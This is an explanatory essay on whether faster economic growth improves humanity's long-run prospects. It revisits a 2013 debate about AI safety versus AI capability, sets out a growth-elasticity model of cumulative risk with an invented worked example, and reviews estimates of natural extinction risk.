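# Does faster economic growth make the long-run future better or worse? AI safety, AI capability and the other processes that growth speeds up unevenly

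## The question, and how to state it precisely

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by the change in real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of a year's output adjusted for price changes, either in total or per person. Few economists doubt that growth has been good for the people who lived through it and for their children. But people who agree about the next few generations disagree about whether faster growth is also good for the whole of the future. Growth brings forward nearly everything that people are working towards, including dangerous technologies and the means of controlling them. It has much less effect on how often earthquakes and wars happen or how quickly people age.

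### The 2013 version

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the best-known version of the question in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 June 2013. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He asked whether worlds with 4% annual growth or those with 1% have the better chance of getting "FAI before UFAI", meaning friendly AI before unfriendly AI.

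Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" (FAI) to mean an AI that is far more capable than people and has goals that are reliably good for them. Unfriendly AI (UFAI) was an equally capable AI without such goals. He thought most ordinary AI research led towards UFAI, even if nobody wanted it, because it made systems more powerful without settling what their goals would be. Researchers now tend to speak of capability work (research and investment that make AI systems more powerful) and safety work (research that makes AI systems reliably do what people intend), which roughly correspond to work towards UFAI and FAI. Yudkowsky also wrote of "Everett branches", the parallel histories in one interpretation of quantum mechanics. Some commenters objected to that, but the argument doesn't depend on the physics and works just as well with two imaginary Earths.

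He had grown up believing that growth was a very large part of what makes life better, and he still thought this an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between safety work and capability work, which made him doubt that faster growth would help. He did not propose slowing the world economy, since any attempt would probably achieve very little and many would be risky. He wanted to know whether a "good and virtuous person" should avoid or seize chances to speed up growth that arose anyway. He had ideas for raising a country's growth rate, but was somewhat reluctant to publish plans that would make everyone worse off if they worked.

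Three people framed the dispute. Yudkowsky tentatively concluded that slower growth improves the odds of safe AI. Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, disagreed with him in the comments and then argued more generally in *On progress and prosperity* (2014) that faster progress is probably mildly good for the long run, but matters far less than which kinds of progress come first. Katja Grace, who went on to run the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied on 24 June 2013 with *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. She concluded that the mechanism Yudkowsky relied on has the opposite effect, so growth should help safety work.

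People kept discussing the question after the exchange. Later posts that link back to *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* include one from May 2020 on whether safety research is harder to split among many people than other AI research, and a series from the same year on an economic model of growth and existential risk.

### Growth rates and levels of output

If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 70 years at 1% growth and 18 years at 4%. Over a lifetime, output doubles about once at 1% growth and about four times at 4%.

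A higher growth rate is easy to confuse with a higher level of output. Suppose a reform makes the economy permanently 1% more productive, and growth then continues at its old rate. Output stays 1% above where it would have been, and the economy reaches each later level of output ln(1.01) / ln(1 + g) years sooner, where g is the annual growth rate. At 2% growth, that is about six months.

| Yearly growth | Time for output to double | Output after 50 years (start = 1) | How far a one-off 1% rise brings later levels forward |
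|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.6 | 12 months |
| 2% | 35 years | 2.7 | 6 months |
| 4% | 18 years | 7.1 | 3 months |

The lead stays at six months, so a level of output that was 50 years away is now 49 and a half years away, and one that was 200 years away is now 199 and a half. If growth instead rises permanently from 2% to 3%, the lead keeps widening. The economy then takes about 33 and a half years to achieve what would have been 50 years of growth, and about 67 to achieve a century's worth.

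"1% more growth" could mean a rise from 2% to 3% (one percentage point) or from 2% to 2.02% (growth that is 1% faster). The second change is a fiftieth of the first. It puts the economy about six months ahead after 50 years, the same gain as from the one-off rise in output, and about a year ahead after a century.

Income per person in the United States has grown at a surprisingly steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, the economist Charles Jones notes in a paper for the Jackson Hole Symposium (Jones 2023). Total world output has grown faster, because population has grown too and poorer countries have been catching up. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to $74 trillion, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. So Yudkowsky's 4% is close to the world's recent growth rate, while his 1% would be a marked slowdown. In practice,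 a reform, a charity or a blog post could change the growth rate by only a small fraction of a percentage point, far less than the gap between his two rates.

GDP is only a stand-in for what matters here, which is how far technology has advanced. People use it because they believe it closely tracks any ideal index of economic or technological progress. The economist Philip Trammell argues that this belief is wrong, though he grants that GDP is a good guide to prosperity between regions in a given year and within one region over time. But a dangerous technology does not arrive when GDP reaches a set level. The table's six-month estimate of how far a milestone moves therefore assumes that technology advances in step with output, and it fails for any milestone where that isn't true.

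### Long-run outcomes and existential catastrophe

The long-run outcome is how well things go for humanity and its successors over all future time. The next few generations are a small part of that if civilisation lasts. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe but was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. A collapse with no recovery would be one even if millions of people survived, and so would a permanent takeover by AI systems that left people alive but powerless.

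*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who publish in the field about a similar idea, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median estimate of its probability was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put it above 10%. They also disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress over the following five years would be best for humanity's future. These opinions are weak evidence of the true risk, because they concern something that has never happened, but they are better evidence that the worry extends well beyond the few people who were arguing about it in 2013.

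Whether faster growth is good in the long run depends largely on how it affects the risk of catastrophe, because growth cannot go on for ever. At 2% a year, output would multiply by about 10^86 in ten thousand years, which no physical economy could manage. Once growth has slowed to a crawl, it makes little difference to anyone's standard of living whether their ancestors got rich in 2100 or in 2150. If civilisation gets that far on either path, the fast path's advantage fades, but the effects of a catastrophe along the way would not. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches the same point from the study of research policy, finding that whether civilisation goes extinct or collapses is the main crux in deciding if faster science is desirable. The paper favours faster science and puts the chance that it is good for us at more than 90%.

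A civilisation might avoid extinction and still settle permanently into bad institutions or values. The definition covers this if the loss is great enough. Smaller permanent differences are also part of the long-run outcome, but it is much harder to say anything useful about them.

### The same development, sooner

A world that grows more slowly is poorer at any given date, but it reaches the same level of wealth later. When asked whether slower growth would be better, most people instead picture the present world with less money, and so with worse schools, shabbier hospitals and angrier politics. That makes the answer look obvious, but it is the wrong comparison because it treats the slower-growing world as if it stayed poorer forever.

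Yudkowsky offered a better comparison in the discussion under his post. He imagined a world that grew faster after 1913 and reached our 2013 level of economic development in 2003, and asked whether its people would be in a slightly better or slightly worse position to make AI safe. If growth over the real century averaged 2% a year, the faster world needed about 2.2%. He rightly thought this a much subtler question than whether a poorer world would be less wise. Both worlds have the same computers, universities and income, but the faster one lacks whatever happened in the ten missing years and has had less time for anything people can only learn, build or agree on as time passes.

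This comparison needs a notion of the level of development, meaning how far technology and wealth have advanced, regardless of the year. Christiano used much the same notion. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, life in the nineteenth century would have been far more pleasant, but afterwards the same things would have happened a hundred years earlier. Speeding up every process equally would make history happen sooner without changing its course, so Christiano's case for growth rests on the processes that do not speed up.

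Stating the comparison this way separates wealth effects from pace effects. A wealth effect comes from being richer at a given date. A country that is richer in 2040 can spend more that year on monitoring for new diseases. A pace effect comes from having become richer quickly. A country that reached its 2040 income by 2035 has had five fewer years to train inspectors, pass laws or get used to a new technology. Christiano pointed out that wealth effects do not depend on how fast the wealth accumulated, and so cannot by themselves make people better at handling the problems they meet at a given level of development. If the technology for making new pathogens also arrives five years early, the country faces it with the same monitoring budget it would have had on the slower path. The extra money in 2040 helps against an asteroid, whose arrival date does not depend on growth, but not against a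 danger that arrived early along with the money.

Many casual arguments for growth cite the effects of being wealthy ("rich countries are more peaceful"), but the question is about the effects of growing faster. Those are hard to observe, and even their direction is uncertain. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post feared that slow growth makes a society bitter and cutthroat, and so a bad place to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky replied to a similar suggestion that one could as easily expect a slow-growing society to take warnings about technology seriously and a fast-growing one to charge ahead on everything.

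Pace effects are difficult to ignore when the speed-up is extreme. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks the reader to imagine the scientific and technological developments that would arrive by 2125 at the usual rate happening in ten years instead. It argues that advanced AI is likely to cause something like this, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields that rely on slow or costly experiments. It claims that people would struggle to make decisions quickly enough, but not that the fast century would turn out worse than the slow one. If a century of progress took ninety years instead of ten, the pace effect could be real but very small.

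Faster economic growth is also different from faster AI progress. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers whether AI should come sooner, since a safe superintelligence might help people handle other dangerous technologies that are on their way, such as synthetic biology. Speeding up AI alone changes the order in which technologies arrive, whereas growth that sped up every field equally would make them all arrive earlier in the same order.

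### Which growth?

"Faster growth" covers many different events, some of which may be good for the long run and others bad. A commenter in the 2013 thread pointed out that GDP adds up almost everything people do, so it cannot change while all else stays equal. Anyone judging the effect of faster growth therefore has to say what caused it. Another commenter gave the example of a cold war between the United States and China, which would slow the world economy while directing money into advanced technology with military uses. He added that research is such a small part of GDP that almost any other influence on it could outweigh the effect of growth, and Yudkowsky agreed. Besides the cause, anyone judging the question needs to settle four things.

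One question is whether the change is one-off or lasting, because a one-off rise moves the economy ahead by months, while a lasting one can move it ahead by decades. Jones argues that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people worldwide who are searching for new ideas, though the two rates need not be equal. More schooling and a larger share of investment going into research have also raised American growth since the 1950s, but neither can rise forever. Many policies described as raising the growth rate may therefore raise it only for a while, leaving living standards at a higher level.

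It also matters whether growth consists of more output per person, more people or more capital, because each affects research differently. Grace's reply to Yudkowsky applies to growth "without substantial population growth", in which each researcher gets more done in a career. Adding researchers instead means that more of them work in parallel. Jones (2024), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, notes that a computer makes one worker more productive, whereas a new idea can do the same for any number of workers. But computers are also a direct input to AI capability work, so an economy that grows by making more chips might advance AI much further than one that grows by building houses. Yudkowsky distinguished improvements in computer hardware from ordinary growth, and was much more confident that a hardware slowdown was good news than that a recession was.

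It also matters where the growth happens. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from Coefficient Giving, uses "frontier" to mean the country or group of countries with the highest levels of technology and GDP per person. Output per person at the frontier has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Growth there requires new technology, whereas catch-up growth in poorer countries comes largely from adopting existing technology, so it can lift people out of poverty with little effect on when dangerous technologies are invented. One of the 2013 commenters argued that Yudkowsky's worry therefore doesn't apply to the poorest countries, since they contribute very little to research. That argument no longer holds once a country has caught up enough to do frontier research of its own, as China has.

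Finally, AI itself may be the source of the growth. In that case the technology that people fear is already here, or nearly so, and is causing the extra growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work, and finds that growth there comes from expanding computing power. Growth and AI are hardly separate in such an economy, so it makes little sense to ask how one affects the other. Grace (2026), in *AI*, describes the technology as the industrialisation of cognitive labour, which suggests that this kind of growth would be more like a vast increase in the number of workers than a rise in each worker's output.

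Estimates of how much AI will speed up growth differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that it would add 0.07 percentage points a year, according to a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*. Coefficient Giving examines the case for growth above 30% a year this century. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, Acemoglu's figure means it would complete a century's worth of growth a little over three years early. At 30% a year, the same growth would take seven and a half years.

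### Sign and size

We can ask about the sign of growth's effect on the long-run future, meaning whether faster growth helps or harms, or about the size of that effect. The people in the 2013 exchange were partly talking past each other because some cared about the sign and others about the size. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano roughly guessed that if Yudkowsky's account were entirely correct, a year in which the economy was 1% more productive might make the future 0.002% worse. He gave the account less than one chance in a hundred, which reduced the expected harm to 0.00002%, so small that he thought almost any other effect of growth would outweigh it. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about the sign.

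Each of them had a reasonable use in mind. The sign of the effect is enough for someone who can speed up growth without giving anything up and only wants to know whether to refrain. Its size matters when there is a trade-off. A person choosing between a career in growth policy and one in safety work needs to know which does more good. Anyone willing to accept slower growth for the sake of the distant future also needs to know the size, because the harm to people alive now and their children is not speculative.

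The sign of the effect may also depend on the size of the change. John Maxwell, another commenter on the post, suggested that the best growth rate may be in the middle, fast enough to keep people peaceable and patient but not so fast that technology gets far ahead of them. If he is right, raising growth from 1% to 2% could improve the long-run outcome, while raising it from 4% to 30% could make it worse.

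## Why uneven speed-up decides the answer, and how to calculate it

Since an equal speed-up of everything would be neutral, Christiano's case for growth rests on bad events whose timing depends more on the passage of time than on economic growth. He summarized the argument in the comments under Yudkowsky's post and developed its parts in several 2013 essays on his blog, Rational Altruist.

### Speeding up everything at once

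Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, compared progress to a journey. Going faster changes how soon we arrive but not where we are heading, so it isn't worth much unless we are in a rush.

There are a few reasons to hurry. People alive now would like to see the benefits of growth, though that concerns the next few generations rather than the long run. Stars also burn down and distant galaxies drift out of reach, so a civilisation that starts to spread a year earlier can reach more of them, but the gain is a very small fraction of the total.

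A harder problem for the neutral view is that whether a general advance is good or bad depends on how humanity ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a short burst that puts every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because of a comet, people lose one year at today's standard of living and gain one at the far more advanced standard they have reached by the end. If humanity instead destroys itself on reaching some level of technology, the end also comes a year sooner, so the burst only removes a year. Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth.

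In both cases, though, only one year is at stake out of a future that might last millions of years, so a change in the chance of having that future at all would matter much more. According to *Speeding up development*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nick Beckstead made a similar distinction in 2013. He separated the benefits of speeding up development from those of "trajectory changes", which include reducing existential risk, and from "proximate benefits" such as curing a child's blindness. In Beckstead's terms, Christiano's case for growth is that speeding up development changes the trajectory as a side effect.

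### The argument by subtraction

Christiano (2013), in *Taxonomy of change*, sorted everything that happens in a year into ten categories: changes in the universe at large (such as galaxies moving apart), disasters, the use of natural resources, social and political change, changes in individual people, the mere passing of time, technological progress, economic progress, philosophical progress, and the building of infrastructure. He took the year's events as a whole to be neutral. Since some of them, such as disasters and the loss of resources, are clearly bad, the rest must be good on balance.

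Suppose a year's events have no net effect on humanity's long-run prospects, and that the year's wars and disasters do three units of damage. The rest of the year's events must then do three units of good. A world that grows faster gets more of that good for each unit of damage.

One reader of the 2013 essays complained that Christiano seemed to assume his conclusion, that net progress was worth about nothing. Christiano admitted that the argument felt like begging the question, but denied that it was. His defence was fair, because the zero follows from the comparison, not from an estimate of how well a particular year went. If every part of history happens a year earlier, the course of history stays the same. Any effect on the long-run future therefore depends on the claim that some parts do not move.

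Under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano described which processes growth speeds up and which it doesn't. Growth fully speeds up most of what people are trying to do. When Yudkowsky asked for examples other than AI, Christiano listed manufacturing, education, better ways of arguing, more efficient charity, governance and all of the sciences, and ended with "Everything that everyone is working on, everywhere in the world." Growth doesn't change the pace of ageing, disease, natural disasters or swings of mood. Accidents, conflicts and the depletion of resources speed up by less than the economy does, because growth accelerates only some of their causes. For example, a war takes weapons and money, which a faster economy supplies sooner, but it may also take an old grievance or a ruler's death, which growth doesn't speed up.

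So fewer bad events happen before any given milestone. Suppose five major wars would ordinarily happen in the 50 years before some technology arrives. If growth brings the technology forward to year 40 without making wars more frequent, four will happen before it arrives. If wars become 10% more frequent, the number is 4.4, still fewer than five.

Ageing works the same way. Christiano imagined everything becoming 1% more efficient and pointed out that each person would then get 1% more education over a lifetime, because people would not age or die any sooner. If the economy moved 25% faster, a scientist with a 40-year career would work through what had been 50 years of development. The world would lose fewer experienced people before reaching any given milestone and would spend less of its effort training replacements.

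All this favours growth as long as people are mostly trying to do good. If they were mostly trying to do harm, it would be better for them to be interrupted, as many tyrants have been by old age, and growth would reduce the number of interruptions.

### Growth elasticity

Christiano compared how much different processes speed up without putting a number on each. The growth elasticity, e, is the percentage by which a process speeds up when the economy grows 1% faster. If 1% faster growth makes wars 0.4% more frequent per year, the elasticity of war is 0.4.

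One way to estimate e is to ask what share of the events depends on economic activity. If four-fifths of serious accidents happen in factories, laboratories and transport, in proportion to the work done there, and the other fifth happen at a steady rate each year, then 1% more activity produces 0.8% more accidents per year, so e is 0.8.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, owencb applied the same measure to something good, the growth of the movement concerned about AI risk. He thought the elasticity of the movement's growth with respect to economic growth was what mattered. He expected it to be between 0 and 1, but was more confident that it was above 0 than that it was below 1.

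The effect on risk follows in a few lines. Take a stretch of development that would last T years at the ordinary pace, and a danger whose yearly hazards over that stretch add up to H. With a speed factor of s, the economy covers the same stretch in T/s years. Meanwhile the danger per calendar year is s^e times what it was, if the elasticity stays the same for large changes as for small ones. Multiplying the new yearly danger by the new number of years gives:

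new cumulative hazard = H × s^e × (1/s) = H × s^(e−1)

If e is below 1, the exponent is negative and faster growth reduces the danger. If e is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth makes no difference. If e is above 1, faster growth increases the danger. The formula still works if the danger rises and falls along the way, because the same factor applies at every level of development. It assumes that the danger depends on how developed the world is and how fast it is developing, but not on the date.

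A state risk is a danger that builds up with each year spent in a given condition. Living with nuclear arsenals, for example, might carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per year. Growth doesn't change that yearly rate, so e is 0 and the cumulative hazard becomes H/s. Over fifty years, H is 0.05. If growth compresses the same development into 40 years, the cumulative hazard falls to 0.04.

A transition risk is a danger the world faces once, in passing from one level of development to the next. Suppose the first use of some technology has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, however long the world takes to reach it. Faster growth brings that first use forward but doesn't change the 5% chance. In the formula, faster growth concentrates the same risk into fewer years, so the risk per year rises by the factor s. This means that e equals 1 and H doesn't change.

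Natural disasters are the clearest state risks. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, thinks economic and technological progress reduces the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar flares, since it may give people better ways to predict or prevent the damage. The formula already includes this benefit, because at each level of development the fast world has the same telescopes and food stores as the slow one but gets them sooner. A complex economy might also collapse after a shock that a simpler one would have survived. If that vulnerability comes from the level of development, both worlds go through it, and the faster one spends less time at each stage.

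An elasticity can be negative or greater than 1. If growth makes people less inclined to fight, faster growth means fewer wars per year, and the elasticity of war is negative. If developing a new technology faster makes it more dangerous, perhaps because regulators had eight years to prepare instead of ten, its elasticity is above 1. The formula therefore accounts for a safeguard that takes calendar time by using a higher e for the danger it guards against.

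### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the economy runs 25% faster, so s = 1.25, over a stretch of development with four dangers. Each H includes only existential catastrophes, so most wars and nearly all accidents contribute nothing.

| Danger | H at the ordinary pace | Elasticity e | H when s = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0004 |
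| War | 0.1000 | 0.4 | 0.0875 |
| Accidents | 0.0500 | 0.8 | 0.0478 |
| New technology | 0.1000 | 1 | 0.1000 |
| Total | 0.2505 | | 0.2357 |
| Chance of survival, exp(−H) | 77.8% | | 79.0% |

The war figure, for instance, is 0.10 × 1.25^(0.4−1), or 0.10 × 0.875. Overall, the faster economy raises the chance of survival by a little over one percentage point.

About 85% of the gain comes from war. Natural hazards have the lowest elasticity, but they contribute less than 1% of the gain because they posed so little risk to begin with. If the elasticity of war were 1 instead of 0.4, survival would rise only from 77.8% to 78.0%. The elasticities of the large dangers are therefore much more useful for judging whether growth is safe than the fact that earthquakes don't depend on GDP.

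New technology is one of these, and the example assumes that developing it faster does not make it more dangerous. If its elasticity were higher, faster growth would increase the technological hazard in the table while still reducing the others. The two effects cancel at an elasticity of about 1.62, where a world moving 25% faster has about 15% more technological hazard, enough to offset the reduction in hazards from war, accidents and nature. Above that elasticity, faster growth does net harm.

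The break-even value depends on how large the speed-up is. For a very small one, the change in total hazard is approximately

−(s − 1) × the sum of (1 − e) × H over all the dangers

and in the example that sum is 0.0705 when e for new technology is 1. Growth then stops helping when e for new technology reaches about 1.7. If the economy runs twice as fast, the break-even value drops to about 1.49. Each further increase in speed removes less of the hazard from war and accidents, because less of it is left to remove, while a danger with an elasticity above 1 keeps growing. With an elasticity of 1.65, making the economy 1% faster would slightly improve the odds and making it 25% faster would slightly worsen them. This is the pattern that Maxwell suggested, with the best growth rate somewhere in the middle, and it needs no change in anyone's temperament.

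If new technology has an elasticity of 1, its hazard stays at 0.10 however fast the economy grows, so faster growth can't raise the chance of survival above 90.5%.

### Do wars and accidents matter in the long run?

Yudkowsky objected that the events on Christiano's list had little to do with the fate of humanity. Ageing, disease and natural disasters, he wrote, "seem very loosely coupled to astronomical benefits". He asked how anything else would affect the race between safety work and capability work. He argued that more capital was useful only as an input to something else. He could not see how terrorism would make AI go badly, since terrorists would never have better-funded AI researchers than MIT, Google or Goldman Sachs.

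He asked for at least one concrete scenario in which faster growth helps even if there is a "local FOOM", where a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. He thought a specific story would let people find its weak points, and suspected that people still held vague hopes about the benefits of growth because nobody had spelled them out.

Christiano found the demand strange but tried to meet it with examples. A better-educated person deciding whether to run a new AI system is more likely to wait when waiting is right. When researchers argue over which of two approaches is safer, the sound argument is more likely to win in a culture with better habits of debate. People trying to win a war or prevent a social collapse have strong reasons to run a less safe system or follow a riskier line of research. Governments facing fewer emergencies can give more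 attention to funding careful work or helping researchers coordinate.

Yudkowsky then asked what any of this had to do with a higher growth rate. He argued that the world still faces the decision at the same level of scientific development, and that faster growth only leaves less time to think before then. Christiano replied that wars do not speed up one-for-one with growth, so fewer of them happen before the world reaches that level.

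His reply works for only some of the harm that wars do. Wars leave lasting damage, such as ruined institutions, distrust between governments and stocks of weapons, and a world that has been through four wars may have less of it than one that has been through five. But his examples are mostly about people making decisions under pressure, which depends on whether a war is going on at the time. If growth leaves the yearly frequency and length of wars unchanged, both worlds are at war for the same share of the time, so the faster one is no less likely to be at war in the month when someone decides whether to run the system. Faster growth helps here only if the dangerous period lasts for years, so that growth can shorten it and leave less time for wars to break out.

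The worked example can include the part of Christiano's answer that still holds. Suppose that 0.02 of the 0.10 hazard from new technology exists only because earlier wars have damaged people's ability to handle it. That 0.02 should have the elasticity of war, 0.4, instead of 1. The total hazard then falls by a further 0.0025, and survival rises by another 0.2 percentage points. This gain is small, and a modest increase in danger from haste would cancel it.

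They also disagreed about how far to trust detailed stories about the future. Christiano did not think he could have done any useful forecasting in this style from 1800 or 1900. He gave the example of economic progress in 1600, whose main effect was obviously not on how people would one day organise AI research. He argued that the longer the gap between the growth and the AI work, the more the indirect effects dominate. This argument was stronger in 2013, when powerful AI might have been many decades away, than it is now. If transformative AI arrives soon, extra growth in the 2020s has little time to spread indirect benefits.

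Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's assumption that educated people with fewer distractions would decide sensibly. He said the history he had read contained far more "jaw-dropping stupidity" than Christiano's forecasts did. Another commenter asked whether his view reflected hindsight bias, since decisions that look stupid now may have looked reasonable to intelligent people then.

### Are people mostly doing good?

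In *The value of prosperity*, Christiano (2013) asked what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1%. He argued that the main benefit would be to speed up the processes people pay for. He conceded that some bad events are by-products of productive activity, and that what individuals want for themselves may not be good for society. He treated the size of the net effect as an open question that needed better estimates.

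If a by-product of steelmaking causes a fixed amount of harm per tonne, the world does the same total harm on its way to a given level of development whether it takes 40 years or 50, so the elasticity is 1 and faster growth is neutral. The elasticity is above 1 for harms that nature or people repair at a fixed yearly rate. For example, if a pollutant breaks down slowly, releasing the same quantity over fewer years produces a higher peak, which is more dangerous if there is a threshold above which the pollutant does irreversible damage.

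GiveWell notes that progress might worsen a shortage of oil, food or water by speeding up consumption, or ease it by producing better extraction methods and substitutes. Christiano put resource depletion among the processes that speed up less than the economy. That seems right for whatever people use to stay alive, because a population that reaches its goals sooner will have used less of it by then. It seems wrong for an aquifer that refills at a rate growth doesn't change, because drawing the same water in 40 years instead of 50 leaves less time for rain to replace it.

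Private aims that conflict with the common good are a more serious problem for Christiano's argument. He described war as the product of decisions "unusually misaligned with aggregate welfare", and he was right that most people are not trying to start one. But governments do try to build better weapons, and companies try to get dangerous products to market before their rivals. This work can bring a catastrophe closer even if nobody involved wants one, and because people pay for it, growth speeds it up fully. Technological progress can also make it easier for an oppressive government to gain power over much of the world, a risk that GiveWell includes on the same list.

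If protective projects speed up by the same amount as dangerous ones, the effects cancel out and growth is neutral again. Growth does harm when dangerous projects respond to it more strongly than protective ones, or when protection depends on something that more money can't speed up. Because people are mostly well-meaning, a random interruption plausibly does more harm than good, which supports Christiano's treatment of disasters and ageing. People's good intentions are much weaker evidence about dangerous technology, where well-meaning people often have bad incentives, so we can't infer from them whether growth is neutral or harmful.

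### From mildly good to nearly neutral

By 2014, Christiano was arguing against people who claimed much more for progress than he did. They argued that technological, economic and social progress had always improved lives and helped societies cope with their problems, so more of it should be very valuable. He accepted this for the people of the next hundred years, and perhaps even the next five hundred. But he thought the historical record was easy to explain without supposing that progress improves the distant future. Better technology makes life better for those who have it and makes the next technology easier to develop. Once we know this, the record gives no further reason to expect a benefit after growth ends.

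He then considered the objection that richer and more advanced societies would deal better with later threats. He answered that people create almost all the problems that could permanently change human affairs. Asteroids, natural climate change and the ageing of stars are very slow by comparison. Progress helps people cope with the problems they create, but it also brings those problems forward "at almost the same rate".

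He was claiming, in effect, that most of the hazard has an elasticity close to 1. If every danger in the worked example had an elasticity of 0.95, an economy running 25% faster would reduce the total hazard by only about 1%, from 0.2505 to 0.2477, and raise survival by 0.2 percentage points. That is still an improvement, so his 2014 position doesn't contradict his 2013 comments. He had never claimed that the benefit was large, and in 2014 he was explaining why it was probably small. Cutting the hazard from new technology by 15% would do as much good as the whole 25% speed-up in the original example, which helps explain why he cared more about which kinds of progress come first.

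He was also unconvinced by the idea that fast progress builds momentum and makes a society work better. He observed that technology had advanced more or less continuously for about a thousand years, with setbacks but no sign of stopping permanently. If there is little risk that we will stagnate long enough for something to kill us, momentum does little to make us safer. He accepted that faster progress might make people nicer, and that this could help, but considered the idea speculative.

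A reader of the essay made a good case that natural and other outside dangers matter. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are rare, but they become likely over a long enough period, and contact with hostile aliens might too. Even a risk of 0.01% a year adds up to almost 10% over a thousand years. Whether anyone survives such an event could depend on how advanced the world's technology is in the year it happens.

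Christiano thought the yearly risk from all of these was below 0.01%, but more importantly, he argued that the thousand years are irrelevant. Suppose people will be safe from asteroids once they reach some level of technology. Reaching it a year earlier spares them one year of asteroid risk, whether it would otherwise have taken fifty years or a thousand. An extra year of progress therefore avoids exactly one year of risk from the dangers that growth doesn't speed up. Dangers that growth partly speeds up count in proportion to 1 − e.

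We can now compare the benefit with the harm that Yudkowsky feared. If the whole economy runs 1% faster for one year, it gains a hundredth of a year. If the outside risk is 0.01% a year, that reduces the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.0001%, or one in a million. This is five times Christiano's guess for the expected harm through AI from the same boost, which was 0.00002%. If the outside risk is 0.002% a year, the benefit and the harm are equal, and if it is lower still, the harm is larger. Natural disasters alone may therefore not be enough to support Christiano's claim that almost any other effect of growth would outweigh the AI effect.

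Faster growth reduces risk much more if the chance of a civilisation-ending war is substantial and wars do not become more frequent as the economy speeds up. If the stretch of development in the worked example lasts 50 years, reaching its end a year earlier removes about 0.14 percentage points of hazard, nearly all of it from war. That is around fourteen times Christiano's upper limit for outside dangers. He wrote in 2014 that people barely had the means to ruin the future yet, except possibly through climate change or a particularly bad nuclear war. Unless haste makes new technology more dangerous, whether growth is mildly good or almost exactly neutral depends largely on how much weight those exceptions deserve.

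## What is known about natural hazards, ageing, war, accidents and resources

Christiano's argument depends on some bad events not speeding up as much as the economy does, but he gave no figures for how strongly any of them responds to growth. Most statistics about these dangers compare rich countries with poor ones, or the present with the past, so they show the effect of wealth. But the growth elasticity e depends on whether a faster-growing world has more of these events per year than a slower-growing one at the same level of development.

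An economy can grow faster only by doing certain things faster, mainly research, investment and building. Most economic activity, such as baking bread or driving buses, is none of these, and at a given level of development a faster-growing economy does no more of it per year than a slower one. Suppose one economy doubles its output at 2% a year and another at 2.5%. The first takes 35 years and produces 50 times its starting annual output in that time. The second takes 28 years and produces 40 times. If each loaf or bus journey carries some danger, the faster economy faces a fifth less of it while doubling, and e is 0. If the danger comes instead from each new bridge or experiment, and doubling output takes the same number of them on either path, the total danger is the same and e is 1.

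### Natural hazards

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated an upper limit on the yearly rate of human extinction from natural causes. They based it on the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years, because a list of hazards could omit ones that nobody has discovered. If the yearly rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The same one-in-ten test gives 1 in 870,000 for our genus, *Homo*, which is about two million years old.

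These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them. The one in ten is the chance of surviving so long at a given rate, which is different from the chance that the rate is that high. Estimating the latter also requires a view about which rates were plausible before taking survival into account.

Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with models in which a species must reach some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction were frequent, the few species that reached the step would have done so unusually quickly, so they would have only a short history. In their simplest model, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction fails if a species always needs about 200,000 years to develop science. They find that implausible,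 partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

The known hazards are consistent with these limits. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years, and those at least 5 km across about once in six million. Estimates for eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 17,000 years to once in 1.1 million. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years was 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. Eruptions this large therefore don't usually come close to ending the species.

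The limits apply to extinction but not to a permanent collapse of civilisation, and we know much less about how often natural hazards would cause such a collapse. Hunter-gatherers might survive an eruption that would destroy a society dependent on harvests and shipping. Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and applying the one-in-ten test to that period rules out only annual rates above roughly 1 in 4,300.

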